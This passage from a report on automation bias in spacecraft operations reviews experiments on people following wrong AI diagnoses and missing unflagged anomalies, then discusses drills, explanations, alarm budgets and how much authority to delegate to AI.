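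In the first experiment, 14 engineering students worked without help and 42 had an automated aid. For some, the aid only gave a diagnosis. For others, it also listed the necessary actions, and for the rest, it carried out those actions once the student confirmed. The researchers warned all 42 to check the aid's diagnoses.

The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students who used the aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 without an aid identified the same fault correctly. The share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the three versions of the aid, so limiting an AI to diagnosis may not protect a mission from commission errors.

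The aid also had clear benefits. When it was right, students with the aid made almost no errors and worked faster, while those without it diagnosed about 91% of faults correctly. If *r* is the share of faults that the aid diagnoses correctly, the two groups would get the same number right when

*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.57 = 0.91

This gives an *r* of about 79%. An aid more accurate than that would lead to more correct diagnoses, if people relied on it to the same extent. But the aid would probably do worst on unfamiliar faults, which may be the most dangerous to the spacecraft.

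Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had apparently checked it. They had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong, but they spent less time on each reading than the students who noticed the error.

To find out why, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation right after each student's decision on a wrong diagnosis and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had followed the diagnosis:

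- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them but could not report them correctly. Three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow, although it was much too low.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway.

The researchers call the second pattern "looking-but-not-seeing". Because of it, a log showing an engineer opened the right plots is weak evidence of a real check.

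### When the aid raises no alarm

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) studied missed alarms with 23 students, using an earlier version of the simulation. They told all the students that the aid could fail. During training, about half also experienced two faults that the aid did not report.

In the main session, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to report that fault before a reading went well out of range, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The groups were tiny, and the percentages are consistent with 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11.

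When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the figures were 22% and 18%. A single miss seems to have made the first group more careful. Controllers can learn this way only if somebody discovers the miss, and they could lose the satellite because of the first one.

None of these experiments reproduces a control room. The students trained for a few hours and then saw several faults an hour, while controllers have years of experience and colleagues to consult but may wait months for a serious anomaly. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory sessions cannot show habits that develop over months or years. In experiments with this simulation, the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from about 20% to 75%, so a mission cannot simply copy one of these figures into its safety case.

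### Doctors and pilots

Evidence from medicine helps show whether experience protects people from missing an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
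|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The result probably applies best to ambiguous telemetry, such as a slow drift that could be ageing or a fault. Rating a mammogram takes some judgement, so a doctor may have some reason to defer to the AI. In the Berlin simulation, by contrast, the readings plainly contradicted the wrong diagnosis.

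A medical review, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, also reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine indicates that a case is normal. Controllers get much the same message when a telemetry monitor raises no flag.

Manzey and colleagues cite a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Correct advice improved the pilots' decisions, but wrong advice made them worse than no advice did, especially when it included a recommended action. Pilots have less time than most controllers, so the effect is probably stronger for them, but they can also feel how the aircraft is behaving, while controllers have only telemetry. Experience may not help with every kind of error, since Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

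### How a useful detector can add nothing

A short calculation shows how much complacency a mission can afford. Let *a* be the share of anomalies that the AI misses, *m* the share of those that people also miss, and *d* the share of correct flags that people dismiss. Then

share missed overall = *a* × *m* + (1 − *a*) × *d*

Suppose people working alone miss 10% of anomalies and the AI misses 20%. If people act on every correct flag and stay just as vigilant when the AI raises none, they miss 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%. If they instead miss 50% of the anomalies the AI doesn't flag, the total is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10%, the same as without the AI.

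| People's miss rate without a flag | Correct flags dismissed | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (as vigilant as before) | None | 2% |
| 18% (Berlin students who had experienced misses) | None | 3.6% |
| 50% | None | 10% |
| 80% (Berlin students who had only received a warning) | None | 16% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

The Berlin figures are only illustrations, because that experiment had no unaided group and measured whether students reacted in time. Still, they fall on both sides of the break-even point. The last row shows that even people who stay vigilant can lose the whole benefit if they dismiss one correct flag in ten.

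Controllers' break-even miss rate on unflagged anomalies is their miss rate without the AI divided by the AI's miss rate. The detector that Goetze and colleagues tested on six parameters of an ESA mission missed about 28% of events. If controllers miss 10% of anomalies on their own, that detector would stop being useful once they missed 36% of the anomalies it didn't flag. If an AI misses fewer than 10%, the combined miss rate stays below 10% even if controllers stop looking for unflagged anomalies, as long as they act on every correct flag.

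The 2% result also assumes that the anomalies the AI misses are no harder for people to catch than the rest. They may well be harder, for instance because the signal is faint. If unaided controllers would miss 30% of them, the combined miss rate would be 6% even without complacency. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of complacency, a team has to give the same anomalies to controllers without the tool.

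### Explanations and stated confidence

An explanation can give controllers something specific to check. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, developed one for a detector that reads 16 measurements from four reaction wheels. It is meant to run on board, but the method could also work on the ground. When the detector raises a flag, the program does the following:

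1. It reduces the neural network's internal signals to 50 numbers.
2. It compares these with 50 clusters of earlier cases and calculates how strongly the new case belongs to each.
3. It looks up how often each type of disturbance occurred in those clusters and combines the results into a score for each type.

Suppose a case belongs 70% to a cluster where 90% of the examples were sudden steps, and 30% to another where 20% were. The score for a step is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The program can score the four wheels the same way, so the controller knows which plot to open and what to look for.

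The tests used five known types of artificial disturbance. The scores always add up to 1, so the program would describe a new type of fault as some mixture of those five, which could mislead controllers. The explanation also appears only after the detector flags something, so it can't help with anomalies that the detector misses.

Complacency is more likely when a system gives no explanation, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. But people who look at readings without taking them in could do the same with explanations, so a control centre should test whether its own controllers make better decisions with them. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which tests explanations for ship collision avoidance, is a good model for this test. The researchers made the advice wrong more often on difficult problems, as it probably would be in reality. A trial with only obvious errors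 could make the explanations seem more useful than they are.

Stated confidence is useful only if it is accurate. Of 100 alerts that the system labels "80% likely", about 80 should be real. The language models that de Curtò and colleagues tested would fall far short of this, since they were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Capelli and colleagues want detectors to send confidence levels to the ground, but this is a design aim, not evidence that sending them improves decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident text could make automation bias worse, though the studies it covers did not test this directly.

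### Judging before seeing the advice

Controllers could write down their own diagnosis before the software shows them the AI's. The Berlin results indirectly support this, because 93% of the students without an aid correctly diagnosed the fault that 43% of those with one got wrong. The results do not show how well people would reconcile two conflicting diagnoses, and a controller might abandon a correct one after seeing the AI's.

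This method takes time, so it suits decisions that have serious consequences but can wait, such as declaring a gyro failed. For anomaly detection, an engineer could review the most important telemetry each day before opening the list of alerts, which would preserve an independent check on cases the AI does not flag.

A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers see the AI's answer first. Parasuraman and Manzey report that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. At least one reviewer should therefore work from the telemetry alone.

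### Drills with planted errors

Drills have the best experimental support of these remedies. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed that diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had already received a wrong one. The students who had seen the earlier failure kept checking thoroughly for the rest of the session, even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered.

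The effect of a drill depends on the kind of error it includes. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who had experienced missed alarms looked at the system more often when there was no alarm, but they accepted wrong diagnoses as often as the others. Overall, 74% of the participants accepted wrong diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by the same group, practice with wrong diagnoses improved the checking of diagnoses but not of alarm-free periods. Mission drills should therefore include both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses.

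Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The drills reduced errors without eliminating them, and warnings alone did not prevent them, so these results are consistent with that conclusion. It is less certain how long the benefit of the drills lasts, because the sessions in the second experiment took at most two hours and a controller may go months between anomalies.

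Teams should plant the errors in a simulator or in replayed telemetry, so that nobody commands a real spacecraft in response to a fake fault. They can also use the drills to measure complacency. If the break-even miss rate is 50%, a team could plant 20 anomalies that the AI does not flag. If the controllers missed no more than five, the team could be 95% confident that the controllers' true miss rate in such drills is below 50%. Their miss rate in routine work could be higher, because people who expect a drill tend to pay more attention.

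### Alarm budgets

An alarm budget limits how many alerts a detector may send in a given period, so that false alarms don't put controllers off. NASA engineers noticed this problem when they tried the Telemanom detector on more than 700 telemetry channels. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman et al., 2018) reports that investigating "even a couple false positives can deter users".

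A budget usually means a stricter threshold, so the detector misses more anomalies, but it can still be worthwhile. Suppose controllers dismiss 10% of correct flags because there are so many alerts, which gives the 10% total in the last row of the table above. With a stricter threshold, the AI might miss 25% of anomalies instead of 20%, while controllers dismiss only 2% of correct flags. The total would fall to 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.02, or 4%.

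These numbers are invented, and the remark by Hundman and colleagues comes from a pilot deployment, not a controlled trial of budgets. A team could test its own budget by counting missed anomalies and dismissed flags before and after the change. Counting only alerts would make any stricter threshold look like an improvement.

### What astronauts say they would accept

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) surveyed NASA astronauts and analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth. Of the 123 people invited, 25 completed the survey, for a margin of error of about ±17.6 percentage points. That margin assumes a random sample, but the participants were volunteers. They were crew members, not ground controllers, and most were analog astronauts.

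No participant preferred a fully autonomous AI. Across scenarios from routine checks to a punctured hull, the most popular choice was an "assistant" that carries out commands under supervision. Nearly all participants wanted a human to be able to override the AI at any time, and up to 84% wanted its decisions to be fully explainable. They accepted more risk from AI failures in scientific experiments than in life support, navigation or emergencies. All participants wanted to help develop and train an AI they would fly with.

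Anderson concludes that projects should test AI more rigorously where the consequences of failure are more serious, an approach known as graded assurance. In one scenario, 92% of participants wanted the AI to be at least 99% free of errors. That is reasonable, but an AI that reliable might also make the crew less vigilant. An override also helps only if somebody notices that the AI is wrong.

### How much authority to delegate

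The main argument for giving AI more authority is the growing number of spacecraft. In *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, Halliwell (2026) argues that satellite constellations are becoming too large for people to manage and that no ground team can watch thousands of spacecraft in real time. The asteroid-mining company AstroForge wants to go much further, with a 2027 mission that would receive no commands from the ground after separating from its rocket, as Wall (2026) reports in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*.

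Camp (2026), in *Space tech*, takes the opposite position, arguing that human experts should remain the ultimate decision makers because AI struggles with unprecedented events and a miscalculation can lead to the loss of a spacecraft or lives. Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, similarly considers AI not yet intelligent enough to keep travellers safe in unknown conditions. Because AI is improving so quickly, arguments based on its present limits may not hold for long.

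Anderson gives a more lasting reason to keep people involved in decisions. Software might avoid a piece of debris with a manoeuvre that adds months to a crew's journey. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the crew values and which risks it would rather take, so Anderson suggests that the AI present several options and let people choose.

Fleet size only partly supports Halliwell's argument, because the alert rate affects the workload as much as the number of satellites does. If each of 5,000 satellites produces one alert a month that takes ten minutes to review, the total is about 28 hours of work a day, which a handful of engineers could do. At one alert per satellite per day, it would be 833 hours a day, or more than 100 engineers on eight-hour shifts. An engineer who had to approve 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift would have 29 seconds for each, and a project should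 not count such approval as protection against the AI's mistakes.

A large fleet also makes some AI errors more dangerous. An operator with thousands of satellites can tolerate losing one, but a wrong command sent to the whole fleet could disable every satellite. The operator can limit this risk by trying a command on a few satellites before sending it to the rest.

Time pressure justifies delegating a decision when the response cannot wait for the next ground-station pass, and spacecraft already switch to safe mode without human approval. An artificial deadline, like the one in SOHO's hurried second recovery, is not a good reason to delegate.

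Reversibility can be hard to judge in advance. Controllers could in principle have switched SOHO's Gyro B back on, but telemetry stopped 50 minutes after they switched it off. A command is safely reversible only if the spacecraft keeps power and communications long enough for someone to undo it.

Applying the three tests together gives different answers for different decisions:

| Decision | Time available | Can people undo it? | Fleet size | Reasonable division of authority |
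|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reschedule routine images | Minutes | Usually | Thousands | AI decides within fixed limits, and people audit a sample |
| Enter a tested safe mode | Seconds or minutes | Usually | Any | On-board software acts, and people plan the recovery |
| Avoid debris, with two days' warning | Days | No, because the burn uses fuel | A few | AI offers options, and a person decides |
| Avoid debris, with hundreds of warnings a day | Hours or days | No | Thousands | AI decides routine burns within fuel and safety limits, and people decide the exceptions |
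| Disable a fault detector | Usually hours | Perhaps not in time | Any | A person decides after an independent review |
| Change software on every satellite | Days or weeks | Perhaps not | Thousands | A person approves each stage, starting with a few satellites |

The hardest case is a large constellation that must make many irreversible burns. Human review of every burn may be impractical, but people can still set the limits, approve unusual manoeuvres and stop the system if its errors increase. The operator would then need evidence about the AI and its safety cage that is strong enough to justify the routine burns without relying on human approval.
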